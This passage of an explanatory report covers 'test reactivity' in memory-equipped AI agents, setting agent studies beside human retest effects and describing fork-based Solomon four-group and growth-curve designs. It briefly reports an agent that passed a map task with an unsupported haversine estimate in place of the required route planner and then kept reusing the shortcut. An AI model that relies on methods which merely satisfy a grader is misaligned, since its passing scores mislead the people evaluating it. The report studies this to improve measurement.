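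### When memory lowers scores

Ye and colleagues at Salesforce retested two memory methods from earlier work, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. Their agent ran on GPT-5-mini and was told after each task whether it had passed. On WebArena's 812 tasks, it passed 54.8% without memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the agent with ReasoningBank passed 49.8% in one order and 50.7% in another, on average about 4.5 points below its score without memory.

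The default order tends to put easier tasks first. In two of the three plotted task sequences, the pass rate without memory started at around 75% and fell below 40% after about the 150th task. The third also started with easier tasks, but its pass rate went up and down in the second half. An agent that follows the default order can therefore fill its memory with experience from tasks it can mostly solve before it meets many hard ones. It doesn't get this easier start when the tasks are shuffled. Bad lessons from failures can't fully explain the lower scores in shuffled orders, though, because Agent Workflow Memory stores only successes and still scored 49.1% and 49.8% in the shuffled orders, down from 54.1% in the default one.

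The loss did not occur on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks involve images, where ReasoningBank scored slightly above the agent without memory in all three orders. Two other models scored lower with memory on one shuffled order of WebArena. The score of gpt-oss-120b fell from 40.6% to 37.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only a point.

Memory also made GPT-5-mini's results less predictable. The researchers ran each setting three times, and in 17 of 24 comparisons the scores varied more from run to run with memory than without it. On tasks in the software platform GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Early luck affects what the agent writes down, which affects its later attempts. Two copies of the bookkeeping agent could take the same January test and end up with different habits, so a tester would need several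 copies to estimate the test's average effect.

### Wrong lessons in memory

Ye and colleagues read some of the agent's ReasoningBank notes to find out what had gone wrong. Many of the lessons would have made sense in a different environment. The agent often advised itself to use programming interfaces, although it could act only through a web browser. It also told itself to ask the user for confirmation, which could leave it waiting until time ran out because there was no user to answer.

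Unclear tasks produced irrelevant lessons. In one task, the agent was asked for something to relieve teeth grinding and was supposed to find a mouth guard in an online shop. It gave medical advice instead and failed, then saved a lesson about collecting a patient's details before giving medical guidance.

A faulty grader had a similar effect. The agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day, but the grader accepted only "0", so the agent concluded that it should also have searched other accounts and guest purchases. In the same way, if a bookkeeping test accepted 4,310 but rejected 4,310.00, the agent might start looking for invoices that do not exist.

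An agent can also keep using a bad method because it succeeded once. In one task, the agent had to determine whether a trip took less than an hour. When the map website failed to show a route, the agent calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula and estimated the driving time from it. The estimate was good enough to pass, so the agent saved the method and reused it on later map tasks, even though it was supposed to use the site's route planner. The earlier in a run the agent saved the method, the more often it retrieved it.

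The researchers then gave the model that writes the memory the grading rules, records of failed actions and a warning against unsupported methods. The score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other. These additions recovered 31% of the loss, but the agent still did better without memory. The cause of the remaining loss is unknown.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 failures by agents with memory on tasks that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without it. A language model judge traced 52% of the failures to a memory the agent had followed. In 70 cases the memory was wrong. In the others, the agent used a valid lesson in the wrong situation, misapplied it or overlooked a better one. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 171 failures. Chance probably caused many of these, since even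 without memory the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved when the researchers reran them. A single new failure is therefore weak evidence that an earlier test did harm.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that when coding agents used memories from other benchmarks, saved checking routines could make them too confident, so they relied on superficial checks and missed what the task required.

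The damage can also depend on how often the agent rewrites its notes. Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller version of their puzzle experiment with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model still solved every puzzle when it summarised all the solutions together, but when it rewrote its memory after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% by the tenth round.

Repeated testing may raise an agent's score at first and lower it later. When agents managed their own memory in the same puzzle environment, GPT-5.5's score rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its score without memory.

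### Which designs measure test reactivity

Measuring test reactivity requires comparing two agents that differ only in whether they took the earlier test. Immediate validity meets this condition for a one-item test with no work afterwards, because Mₜ and Mₜ₊₁ differ only in the update from that item. It measures the effect on the old item but cannot separate item-specific from transferable carry-over. The puzzle experiments by Zhang and colleagues also measure the effect on old items, but in them the model receives correct solutions, which is unusual.

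Two smaller studies compared second attempts with and without memory of a failed first attempt. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), agents retried real Python bugs. The estimated effect of memory was positive in every condition, but there was too little data to show that memory raised the pass rate. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents retried a bolt-unscrewing puzzle with their earlier history cleared, kept or replaced by a structured account of the failure. Memory had no clear effect on completion. Both designs measure test reactivity on failed items, although the bug study also told agents in the memory conditions that their first attempt had failed.

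The identical runs in *SEA-Eval* measure test reactivity in cost if the agent starts with empty memory and nothing except memory changes between runs. Reused prompts may break that condition. The variants only come close to measuring reactivity, because no agent with empty memory attempted them. The sequences with unrelated tasks in between also fall short, because no agent did only the unrelated tasks. The robot study comes close too, but its agent kept the whole session and its objects had moved.

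Ye and colleagues compared agents that had no memory to agents whose memory came from earlier benchmark tasks, as Dong and colleagues did in their held-out tests. The later tasks were new to the agents, so the difference is close to transferable carry-over. But it also includes the effect of the memory system's instructions, which can affect results even when the memory is empty, as they did for GPT-4o in the Game of 24. A better baseline would be the same system with empty memory.

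None of these studies took two identical agents, tested only one, gave both the same months of ordinary work, and then compared them on old and new test items. The bookkeeping company would need that comparison to explain its 12-point gain.

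## Practice effects and panel conditioning in people

Psychologists have known for decades that people who take the same ability test twice usually score higher the second time, even if nothing else has changed. Researchers call this gain a practice effect or retest effect. It makes growth, decline and the effect of a treatment harder to measure. For example, a doctor who retests a patient for early dementia may miss a real decline because the practice effect hides it.

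### Measuring the gain in standard deviations

Ability tests use different scales, so researchers express gains in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread within a group of test takers. Suppose a group averages 50 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A month later the same people take the test again and average 52.6. The effect size is the gain divided by the standard deviation:

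(52.6 − 50) / 10 = 0.26

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations is 3.9 points on an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who scored average on the first test would, with this gain, score higher than about 60% of first-time test takers.

The same gain in points can give different effect sizes in different groups. In *Implications of Short-Term Retest Effects for the Interpretation of Longitudinal Change*, Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008) retested adults aged from 18 to over 80. Age differences widened the spread of scores, which made the gains look smaller when measured in standard deviations. On the speed tests, the standard deviation was typically 1.22 times what it would have been without the age differences. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations in the mixed group would therefore be about 0.32 among people of the same age.

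### How large the gains are

Several research teams have pooled retest studies in meta-analyses. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) covers cognitive ability tests of the kind that employers and colleges use to choose applicants. *Scoring Higher the Second Time Around* (Calamia, Markon and Tranel, 2012) covers the tests that clinicians use to assess memory, attention and other functions. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) covers a wide range of ability tests taken up to four times, with strict rules on participants' age and health. A companion meta-analysis, *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018), covers tests in which people must hold information in mind while processing it.

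| Meta-analysis | Evidence pooled | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Hausknecht and colleagues | 50 studies, 107 samples, 134,436 people | 0.26 |
| Calamia and colleagues | Nearly 1,600 effect sizes | 0.16 to 0.34, depending on the ability |
| Scharfen and colleagues, cognitive ability | 122 studies, 174 samples, 153,185 people | Similar to Hausknecht and colleagues |
| Scharfen and colleagues, working memory | 68 studies, 95 samples, 3,281 people | 0.28 |

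A gain of a quarter of a standard deviation is small, but it requires no training beyond the test itself and is enough to distort a study of slow change. Effects also vary widely around the averages. In the working-memory data, an estimated 95% of the true effects lie between 0.07 and 0.50.

Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) found a much larger gain in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*. They tested 203 people three times, and scores rose by about 10.45 IQ points, or two thirds of a standard deviation, with each new session. Memory tasks showed the largest gains and creativity tasks the smallest. A study this small does little to change an average over more than 100,000 people, but it shows how far the gain on a particular test can depart from that average.

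### Whether the gains level off

The largest gain usually comes between the first test and the second. In the broad meta-analysis, Scharfen and colleagues found no further gains after the third test. This result is an average over many kinds of test, and some kinds show a different pattern.

Working-memory scores kept rising until the fourth test. Compared with the first test, scores on an IQ scale were 4.26 points higher on the second, 7.73 points higher on the third and 12.14 points higher on the fourth. Scharfen and colleagues suggest that these tasks are complex enough to leave people more strategies to discover. However, the later figures come from fewer people, and many of the samples with more than three tests came from training studies. The estimated gain from the fourth test to the fifth was 0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.22, so scores may have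 levelled off after the fourth test or kept rising modestly.

People may keep getting faster at a test after their scores stop improving. Scharfen, Blum and Holling (2018), in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, pooled data on 21,810 people and found that response times kept falling over four tests without reaching a plateau. A tester who counted only correct answers would miss this, just as one who tracked only an agent's success rate could miss the fall in token use that Jiang and colleagues measured.

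Practice effects also fade, but researchers disagree about how fast. In the working-memory data, the gain was 0.32 standard deviations for an immediate retest and shrank by 0.005 with each week between tests. At that rate it would disappear after 64 weeks, but this estimate requires extrapolating a linear trend far beyond most of the data, since the average interval was less than eight weeks. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob cite studies that still detected practice effects after five and twelve years.

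### Why people improve

A person who retakes a test may score higher because they remember particular items, have found better strategies, are used to the format or feel less anxious. The second score is a better measure of their ability than the first if they did badly the first time because they misunderstood the instructions, but a worse one if they have memorised the answers.

Remembering items is the most obvious cause of practice effects, but people remember items imperfectly and often never learn whether their answers were right. *Does Retest Effect Impact Test Performance of Repeaters in Different Subgroups?* examined people who retook a professional licensing test. Those who got the same form twice tended to gain more than those who got a different one, but over a third of the answers on the repeated form were wrong both times. Test takers can also pass items on to other people,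 which is partly why test companies limit how often an item appears, a practice called exposure control.

Strategies may matter more. Someone solving a series of paper-folding puzzles may start by imagining every fold and later notice a shortcut that works for all of them. Fehringer (2023), in *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking*, observed this kind of learning during a single test. The 141 participants solved spatial puzzles at six levels of difficulty. The items within a level looked different but required the same strategy, and no item appeared twice. Accuracy rose over the course of a level, and eye tracking showed that people shifted their gaze towards the relevant parts of the puzzles. So a person, like an agent that writes to memory after each item, may finish a test with a better method than they started with.

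Arendasy and Sommer (2017), in *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, tested this explanation by randomly assigning 960 people to five combinations of test format and retest form. Each person took four ability tests twice, about a month apart. In some conditions the first test was adaptive, meaning a computer chose each item to match the person's performance so far. Adaptive first tests produced substantially smaller practice effects.

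In a later review, *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, Sommer and Arendasy (2025) explain why this might happen. When people have at least a 70% chance of solving an item, they have enough attention left to notice which strategies work. An adaptive test usually keeps the chance near 50%, which leaves little attention for anything but the item itself. According to the review, practice still raised scores when the first test had a fixed set of items and only the second was adaptive, so changing the retest alone did not undo what people had already learned.

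Familiarity and reduced anxiety are less well supported as explanations for retest gains. Several studies have linked them to retest performance, but Sommer and Arendasy report that programmes that only teach people how a test works reduce anxiety and have a negligible effect on scores. If knowing the format were enough to raise scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, these programmes should produce much of that gain before the first test.

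Scores might also rise because testing improves the ability the test is meant to measure. This happens with memorised knowledge such as foreign vocabulary, because recalling a word helps a person retain it. It is unlikely for general reasoning. Sommer and Arendasy conclude from a range of studies that retest gains stay within narrow, test-specific skills and do not extend to general intelligence. A person who scores 4 points higher on a retest of matrix puzzles has probably improved only at matrix puzzles.

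### Identical forms, alternate forms and surface changes

People's scores rise more when they retake an identical test than when they take an alternate form with different items. Summarising several meta-analyses, Sommer and Arendasy give average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations for identical forms and 0.22 to 0.23 for alternate forms, so more than half of the gain remains when the items change.

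The two sets of studies differ in more than the form of the retest. If they were otherwise comparable, the difference of 0.14 to 0.20 would correspond to item-specific carry-over, and the 0.22 to 0.23 would be transferable. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob made a closer comparison with a battery of 16 tests. In their study, 205 adults took different versions about a week apart, and another 227 took identical versions. The researchers had equated the versions, or put them on a common scale, using data from 90 people who took all of them in varying orders. Ageing has almost no effect on scores within a week, so nearly all of the change should come from retesting.

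Whether people gained more from seeing the same items again depended on the ability tested. They did on most reasoning and memory tests, and some of the memory gains were very large. On most tests of speed and spatial ability, the gains were about the same with identical and different items, though on one spatial test people gained more with different items. Vocabulary scores barely changed with either, except that people improved more on a picture-naming test if the pictures were the same. This makes sense if knowing a word depends mostly on having learned it before, while people can find better methods for solving spatial puzzles.

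Sommer and Arendasy report that people often gain almost as much on an alternate form as on an identical one if the alternate form changes only surface features. For instance, a test developer might change the shapes in a puzzle but keep the rule that connects them. A person who worked out the rule on the first test can apply it to the new shapes without remembering any answers.

In the working-memory meta-analysis, the average gain was 0.32 for identical forms and 0.30 for alternate ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scharfen and colleagues think many of the alternate forms used the same digits, letters or positions in a new order, which may explain why the gains were so similar. They also note that many studies did not report which kind of form they used, which makes the comparison less reliable.

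The same issue would arise if the bookkeeping company rewrote task 17 with a new client and new amounts but left the duplicate invoice in place. An agent that had stored only "4,310" would gain nothing, but one that had stored "this ledger task contains a duplicate" would gain as much as before, and the company might mistake its success for general bookkeeping skill.

### Panel conditioning and dropout

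Asking people the same survey questions repeatedly can change the results, even though most surveys have no right answers to remember. A panel study interviews the same people in several waves, often over years, to see how their health, work or opinions change. Panel conditioning is a change in people's answers or behaviour caused by their earlier interviews. A question about savings may prompt someone to open a savings account, which changes both their finances and their answers in the next wave. Someone else may learn that answering "yes" leads to ten more questions and start answering "no", even though their finances are the same.

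*Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior and Related Parameter Estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) reports five field experiments in which researchers randomly chose who would receive a survey, then measured later use of a related product without relying on self-reports. Being surveyed increased the use of water treatment products and the take-up of medical insurance in the three health experiments, but had no detectable effect on borrowing in the two experiments on small loans. Because the survey was randomly assigned, the health results are strong evidence that the questions themselves changed what people did, though the loan results show that this effect can't be assumed in every setting.

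Without random assignment, panel conditioning is easy to confuse with the effect of dropout. Suppose 100 people take a test, and half score 40 and half score 60, for an average of 50. If 20 of the low scorers do not return and everyone else gets the same score as before, the average in the second wave rises to 52.5 even though nobody has improved. A researcher can avoid this mistake by comparing each person's second score with their own first score. But this comparison includes only the people who came back, who may differ from those who left in how much they learn or how fast they age.

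Score gains are also hard to interpret when people choose whether to retake a test. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, studied 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs who retook identical tests. Scores rose on the second attempt and again on the third. But candidates who do badly are more likely to try again, and some of them did badly through bad luck. Those candidates' scores would tend to rise on another attempt even if they had learned nothing.

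### Refreshment samples and rotating panels

One remedy is to add a refreshment sample, a group drawn from the same population in a later wave and interviewed for the first time. Both groups live through the same events, such as a recession or epidemic, so comparing them in the same wave removes the effect of those events. The remaining difference is a mixture of panel conditioning and dropout, because only the original group has lost members since its first interview.

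Some surveys, called rotating panels, continuously replace part of their sample. The best-known is the US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate. Interviewers contact a household for four months in a row, leave it alone for eight months, and return for another four. Each month's sample therefore consists of eight groups of roughly equal size, one for each interview from the first to the eighth.

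The groups are random samples of the same population, so they should report about the same unemployment rate in any given month. But Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017) showed in *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* that groups in their early interviews had higher unemployment rates than groups in later ones, and that the gap had grown over time. Comparing the groups reveals the gap in every month's data but doesn't identify its cause. Panel conditioning may contribute, but households that stop responding may also differ from those that continue, and interviewers do more of the first interviews in person.

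Rotation also limits how much experience anyone can build up, since no household takes part more than eight times. But it means researchers can follow each household for only 16 months.

### Comparing people tested once and twice

Research on ageing needs to separate practice from decline over much longer periods. *Test Experience Effects in Longitudinal Comparisons of Adult Cognitive Functioning* (Salthouse, 2015) separates them by comparing people on their second test with people of the same age on their first. The participants were 18 to 80 years old at the start and took the tests three years apart on average.

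People who return for a second test may have been above average to begin with, so Salthouse subtracts their initial advantage. With L₁ and L₂ for a person's two scores, and P₁ and P₂ for the scores that the method predicts for first-time test takers of the same ages, the estimated effect of experience is:

E = (L₂ − P₂) − (L₁ − P₁)

Suppose a woman scores 0.60 standard deviations above the overall average at age 50, when her predicted score is 0.40. At 53 she scores 0.65, and her predicted score is 0.30. The gap between her actual and predicted scores has grown from 0.20 to 0.35, so the estimated effect of practice is 0.15. Her score rose by only 0.05 because practice added 0.15 while ageing took away 0.10. Someone who saw only her two scores would conclude that she had improved slightly.

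Salthouse found larger practice effects for memory, reasoning and spatial ability than for speed and vocabulary, and smaller effects at older ages and after longer intervals. Between the second and third test sessions, the effect was still above zero for every ability except vocabulary. Because the intervals were about three years, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice effects are gone after 64 weeks.

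Salthouse's correction can overstate the effect of practice because it uses all participants to calculate P₁ but only those who took the test once to calculate P₂. If the people who never came back were weaker from the start, P₂ is too low. The Solomon four-group design avoids this problem by randomizing who takes the first test.

Salthouse also reports an earlier comparison in which people who gained more over about a week tended to change less favourably over about three years. A practice effect measured after a week may therefore be a poor estimate of the effect in a study that lasts for years.

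### What carries over to agents

Salthouse tried to make the same comparison in people as the one between the bookkeeping agent and its untested twin. Because no two people are alike, researchers need random assignment or a correction such as Salthouse's. With an agent, a tester can copy it and its memory state before the January test, then test only one copy.

Agents can also drop out between tests, as people drop out of panels. If the company runs 100 bookkeeping agents with different memories and shuts down the 20 that did worst in January, the June average will probably rise even if none of the others has improved. As in a panel, refreshing the sample would help. The company could include some agents in June that had done the same kind of work but had never taken the test.

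Some of the causes also have rough equivalents in agents. An agent can store an item, a strategy or a note on the required output format, and GPT-4o's program for the Game of 24 is close to the shortcut a person discovers halfway through a test. Anxiety has no obvious equivalent. The explanation that people learn most from easy items may not apply either, because it depends on how much attention a person has left over, while an agent's software can save notes after every item, however hard.

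The most important differences between people and agents are in memory. A person who saw 100 tasks in January will have forgotten most of the details by June. An agent that stores raw attempts still has all of them word for word, and would even after sitting idle for a year if its memory were left untouched. But an agent can also lose everything at once if someone resets its memory, which no tester can do to a person. How much an agent retains therefore depends less on the time between tests than on what happens to its files.

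Agents' scores also don't necessarily level off after three tests. In the puzzle experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 ended below its starting score. The research on healthy adults doesn't suggest a similar decline from repeated testing alone, and their average gains are almost always positive.

The published effect sizes would not apply even to an agent that behaved much like a person, because they are measured in standard deviations of scores among people. The bookkeeping company has only one agent. If that agent's score varies by 3 points from run to run, the company would subtract 0.8 points from the 12-point gain for an effect of 0.26. If it used the spread among ten competing agents, say 15 points, it would subtract 3.9. Neither number measures what the January test left in this agent's memory.

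## Experiments that separate the effect of testing from real growth and chance

Giving an agent the same tasks with memory on and off is the most direct way to measure how much its memory adds to its score. The difference in scores reflects everything the agent has stored, whether from ordinary work or from a test. To separate the two, a tester needs agents with different histories and enough runs to rule out luck.

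### Comparing memory on with memory off

For *Continual Learning Bench* (CL-Bench), Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) built six long tasks, including sales forecasting, work on a code base and poker. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table and column names. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score for a correct answer is the fraction of those queries it didn't use. An agent that remembers where prices are stored should need fewer queries for the next question about prices.

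The researchers run each agent with its history (stateful) and without it (stateless). The gain on question t is the difference in reward:

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

If the stateful agent answers question 8 correctly after one query, its reward is 1 − 1/15 = 0.93. If the stateless agent needs three queries, its reward is 0.80, so the gain is 0.13. A hard question lowers both rewards, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

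The six tasks use different reward scales, so the researchers also calculate a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward)

On a task with a maximum score of 1, an agent that averages 0.5 without memory and 0.6 with it has achieved 0.1/0.5 = 20% of the possible improvement.

The best of 12 combinations of model and memory system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the model's input, achieved 25.4%. GPT-5.4 reached 20.1% with its whole history in the input but only 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much to run. Memory could also make results worse. Over 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a standard unit of stakes) when it played each hand without information from earlier ones, but only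 115 when it kept its own notes.

Some tasks change partway through. The database, for example, gets new tables and formats after question 20. Asawa and colleagues therefore measured the gain on the first question after a change separately from the gain on later questions. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain right after a change, so most of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same version of a task.

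The error margins in CL-Bench are somewhat too narrow. CL-Bench averages five stateful runs for almost every system but uses only one stateless baseline run per task. Within each task, the published standard errors for the gain are the same as those for the stateful reward, so they leave out the chance variation in the single baseline run.

### Matched runs and control episodes

When memory is on, a gain could also come from a hint in the question or from text still visible in the conversation. Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude such explanations in *PAST-Bench*, a benchmark of 204 episodes in 26 families. The software clears the conversation after each episode, so only saved files and records can carry information forward.

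A family begins with "cold" episodes, which measure how the agent does before it could have learned anything. In most families, "learn" episodes then supply a fact, a procedure or a correction. One family, for example, includes a note that a release freeze has moved from 14 June to 16 June. In a later "evaluation" episode, the agent has to write a summary that includes the freeze's current date, which the episode doesn't repeat. The agent attempts each evaluation episode once with access to what it saved and once without, and the prompt, tools, grader and random seed are the same both times.

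Control episodes test other explanations for a gap between the two conditions. Some remove the earlier information, while others supply outdated facts, the wrong skill or irrelevant material that looks similar. The researchers count the gap as evidence of learning only if it is larger than these controls could explain.

In the agent framework Hermes, all seven models scored higher with memory than without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4, whose score rose from 0.51 to 0.75. Gains were much larger for recalling facts (0.23 to 0.37) than for reusing procedures (0.03 to 0.19). But in another framework, Agent-Zero, MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.08 lower with memory.

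Xue and colleagues also checked whether the agent had saved the right information and later opened it. MiniMax-M2.7 had a gap of 0.13 in both Hermes and another framework, nanobot, but the Hermes records gave stronger evidence that the agent had saved the information and then used it. A tester could look for similar evidence after a retest. If the bookkeeping agent never opened its January notes in June, those notes are less likely to have caused its higher score, although they could have influenced other notes that it did open.

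The gap between an agent's scores with and without memory can be misleading unless both scores are reported. When the researchers made Hermes consult its saved records before certain answers, the gap grew from 0.13 to 0.17, even though the score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The gap grew because the score without memory fell further, from 0.53 to 0.38.

### Why memory off is the wrong comparison for a retest

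Xue and colleagues call their matched runs "a strong design control rather than a causal proof". Even a perfect version would not isolate the effect the bookkeeping company wants to measure. If the company turned memory off for the June test, the agent would lose five months of notes on real accounts as well as its notes from the January test. The difference between its scores with and without memory would show how much it had gained from its whole memory, but not how much of that gain came from the January test.

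CL-Bench cannot make this distinction either, because its scored questions are also the agent's only experience. PAST-Bench uses its learn episodes to represent ordinary use, and it does not compare agents that took an earlier test with agents that did not.

A more selective approach is to switch a single memory on or off. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers add one lesson to an otherwise unchanged agent. They measure the lesson's effect on the task that produced it and on "near-transfer" tasks, which follow the same pattern but have different details. They also test the agent on tasks that look similar but should not trigger the lesson, and on tasks it had solved before. Comparing the effects on the original and near-transfer tasks comes close to separating item-specific from transferable carry-over.

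The bookkeeping company could reverse this experiment by deleting all the January entries before June. That would remove what the agent wrote during the test but not what it wrote later because of the test. To measure those later effects, the company would have to run the tested and untested agents separately for the whole period.

### The Solomon four-group design with forks

The psychologist Richard Solomon published a design for this problem in 1949. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) describes it as an extension of the usual experiment, in which researchers test a treatment group and a control group before and after the treatment. Solomon added a second treatment group and a second control group that skip the first test. All four groups take the final test, so researchers can estimate the effect of the treatment, the effect of the first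 test, and whether the first test changes the effect of the treatment.

*Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* used the design to evaluate lessons on stress. It explains that neither control group receives the lessons and only one takes the first test, so the difference between them estimates the effect of practice and memory alone.

In experiments on agents, forks can replace random assignment. A fork is an independent copy of an agent and its memory state that can be tested without changing the original. All the forks start from the same snapshot. The treatment is a history of ordinary work, and every fork that receives it does the same jobs in the same order.

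The scores below are invented and differ from those in the earlier bookkeeping example. Each is the average score of many forks on the same final test. The forks that took an earlier test took the same form at the start.

| History of the forks | Average final score |
|---|---|
| No work and no earlier test | 40 |
| Earlier test only | 49 |
| Five months of work only | 52 |
| Earlier test and five months of work | 64 |

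A company that tested its agent at the start and again after five months would see only a rise from 40 to 64, a naive gain of 24 points. With all four groups, it can divide the gain into three parts:

growth = 52 − 40 = 12

testing = 49 − 40 = 9

interaction = 64 − 52 − 49 + 40 = 3

The interaction is the part of the gain that appears only when an agent has both the earlier test and the work history. For example, the test might teach the agent to check for duplicate invoices, and five months of work might let it refine the check. The interaction can also be negative. This would happen if the test and the work taught the same lesson, because the agent would benefit from it only once. It would also happen if scores were near 100%, because there would be little room for the two gains to add up.

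The effect of testing therefore differs between agents. An agent without a work history gains 49 − 40 = 9 points from the earlier test, while an experienced one gains 64 − 52 = 12. The 12-point gain is the test reactivity R(F) at the end of the five months, because it compares agents whose histories differ only in the test. Likewise, the work adds 52 − 40 = 12 points to an untested agent's score and 64 − 49 = 15 to a tested one's.

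Campbell and Stanley suggest a standard analysis that averages over these cases. The average effect of testing is then (9 + 12)/2 = 10.5 points, and the average effect of work is (12 + 15)/2 = 13.5. These add up to 24 because each average includes half of the 3-point interaction. A company that wants to know how much its agents improve without being tested should use the 12-point effect of work without testing, since the 13.5-point average includes gains that occur only when agents are tested.

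The design can also reveal changes outside the agents' memory. Forks with no work and no earlier test take their only test at the end, with the same memory the other forks had at the start. If they average 46 while the tested forks averaged 40 on their first test, memory can't explain the difference. An update to the model or its software is a likelier cause, and its effect would largely cancel out when the four final scores are compared.

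Some questions need only two of the four groups. The company can measure growth without any influence from testing by comparing the forks that scored 40 and 52, and test reactivity in an experienced agent by comparing those that scored 52 and 64. Campbell and Stanley doubt that the full design is always worth more than twice the effort when a researcher only wants to know whether the treatment worked. But a company that already tests its agents on a schedule should at least keep some untested forks, because no later analysis of the tested agents' scores can fully replace them.

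### Adding a form the agent has not seen

The company also gives forks from both experienced groups a parallel form with unseen items, to measure how much of the 12-point effect of testing in the experienced agent is specific to the original items and how much transfers to new ones. Each fork takes only one form, because a fork that took both could carry lessons from one to the other.

| History of the forks | Old form | Unseen parallel form |
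|---|---|---|
| Five months of work only | 52 | 52 |
| Earlier test and five months of work | 64 | 57 |
| Effect of the earlier test | 12 | 5 |

The 5 points on the unseen form are transferable carry-over, and the other 12 − 5 = 7 points are item-specific. The full gain of 24 points consists of 12 points that untested agents would also have gained from their work, 5 that agents gained from the test and that help on new tasks, and 7 that would disappear if the items changed. The 12-point effect of testing includes the interaction of 3 points. The company can't tell whether those 3 points belong to the transferable or the item-specific part, because it didn't give the unseen form to the forks without a work history.

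This division assumes that the two forms are equally hard. The equal scores of 52 support that assumption, but a tester who didn't run forks without the earlier test couldn't check it. Suppose the unseen form were 4 points harder, so that forks scored 48 on it without the earlier test and 53 with it. Comparing 64 directly with 53 would suggest that 11 points were item-specific. Subtracting each form's own baseline still gives 12 − 5 = 7.

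Unequal forms can still distort the result after the subtraction. One form may contain fewer tasks where a lesson about duplicate invoices could help, or its tasks may be too hard to pass even with the lesson. The effect of testing would then be smaller on that form even if the agent had learned just as much, and the tester would mistake some transferable carry-over for item-specific carry-over. The forms therefore have to match in what they measure as well as in their average score.

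### Growth curves and test schedules

Companies that test many agents over several waves may not have forks from every stage. They can instead fit a growth-curve model, which estimates how scores change over time, with one term for time in use and another for the number of earlier tests:

Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁ × timeᵢₜ + β₂ × testsᵢₜ + β₃ × timeᵢₜ × testsᵢₜ + uᵢ + eᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the score of agent i in wave t. β₀ is the average score of a new, untested agent, β₁ is the growth per month of use, and β₂ is the effect of each earlier test on an agent with no time in use. β₃ is how much the effect of testing changes with experience. uᵢ is how far agent i stays above or below the average across all waves, and eᵢₜ is chance variation in wave t.

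The invented scores on the old form fit this model with β₀ = 40, β₁ = 2.4, β₂ = 9 and β₃ = 0.6. After five months and one earlier test, the expected score is 40 + 12 + 9 + 3 = 64.

The model can separate growth from testing only if the two vary independently. Suppose the company tests every agent when it starts work and then every five months. At the second test, every agent has been in use for 5 months and has taken one earlier test. At the third, every agent has been in use for 10 months and has taken two. Time is always five times the number of earlier tests. Leaving out the interaction for simplicity, the model becomes:

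Yᵢₜ = β₀ + (5β₁ + β₂) × testsᵢₜ + uᵢ + eᵢₜ

On this schedule, the data determine only the sum 5β₁ + β₂. A rise of 21 points per wave is equally consistent with growth of 2.4 points a month plus 9 points per test, growth of 4.2 points a month with no effect of testing, no growth with 21 points per test, or growth of 5 points a month with each test lowering the score by 4 points. Adding a thousand agents on the same schedule would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help choose among these explanations.

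The company could solve this problem by giving half its agents their first test at the start and the other half theirs after five months. At five months, both halves have been in use for the same time, but only the first has been tested before. Under the simplified model with the values above, their average scores are 61 and 52, and the 9-point difference is β₂.

The company should assign test schedules at random or use forks of one agent. Otherwise, if managers order extra tests for agents that make mistakes, the most frequently tested agents will also tend to be the weakest, and testing might then appear to lower scores.

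A straight line also makes a strong assumption, that every earlier test has the same effect. People usually gain most from their first retest, and agents may start to get worse as their memory fills. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent that kept adding lessons without merging or revising them improved at first but eventually performed worse than an agent with no memory. A company with enough data can instead give each number of earlier tests its own term. If every agent follows the same schedule, though, any answer will still depend on what the company assumes about the shape of growth.

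Measuring how long a test's effect lasts raises a similar difficulty, because each follow-up test may renew the effect. Campbell and Stanley report that most writers consider repeated follow-up tests of the same students even more misleading than a test before the treatment. They describe research on persuasion that used a separate group for each delay. The bookkeeping company could do the same by testing one set of forks a month after the January test, another after three months and another after five. Each time, it would also need to test forks that had the same work history but hadn't taken the January test.

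### What a plain retry recovers

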